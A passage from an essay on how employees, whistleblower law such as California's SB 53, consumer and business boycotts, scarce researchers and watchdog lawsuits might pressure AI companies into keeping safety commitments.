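Employees can reveal why a company made a decision, which system cards rarely do. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who wrote that the company's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. No outside grader could have measured that pressure from the published test results.

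Insiders can also bring about change quickly. In May 2024, days after journalists published details of OpenAI's exit agreements, the company dropped terms that could have cost former employees their vested shares if they criticised it. Employees had the documents, journalists could verify them, and OpenAI needed to keep the trust of staff its rivals wanted to hire.

SB 53 protects risk staff who report to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about a report. An engineer outside the risk team who sees a falsified test, or a safety researcher who takes evidence to the Midas Project, may have to rely on weaker general protections.

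Formal whistleblowing policies also do little if employees do not trust them. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Legislators could extend whistleblower protection to all staff and contractors, and cover disclosures to an approved watchdog that can keep dangerous technical details secret.

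### Could a boycott work?

Shoppers could join the 1977 boycott by buying a different coffee, which cost them almost nothing. People can also switch chatbots easily, but their subscriptions may matter little to a company that sells mainly to businesses. If 100,000 people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, the company would lose $24 million a year. That is about 0.035% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026. A single corporate customer could have the same effect by cancelling a large contract.

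OpenAI is more exposed to a boycott because so many individuals use ChatGPT, but a boycott would still need a clear demand and an acceptable alternative. The top three companies are rated C+, C and C, which gives consumers only a modest reason to prefer one over the others. A campaign for one specific change, such as publishing the missing risk tiers, would be easier to win than a campaign for "safe AI", and its success would be easier to verify.

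Business customers have more bargaining power, and some may already consult the ratings. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presents the index to companies that buy AI but warns that its scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Large buyers, such as hospitals or banks, could together ask suppliers the index's questions and refuse to renew contracts with those that do not answer. But their interests differ from the public's. A bank has more reason to ask whether a model leaks customer data than to pay extra for one that refuses to help with biological weapons.

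Governments can even push companies to loosen their restrictions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Researchers may be able to put more pressure on a company than customers can, because skilled researchers are scarce. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Researchers who refused to join a company until it restored a particular promise would deprive it of skills it could not easily find elsewhere. This would work only if enough of them turned down the pay.

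Watchdogs could also sue companies themselves. The California Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed ballot measure that would let certain private individuals and organisations sue AI companies that broke its requirements. A watchdog could then pursue a breach without waiting for the attorney general, and a judge could order the company to hand over internal documents. The watchdog would still have to pay its lawyers, so small organisations might bring very few cases.
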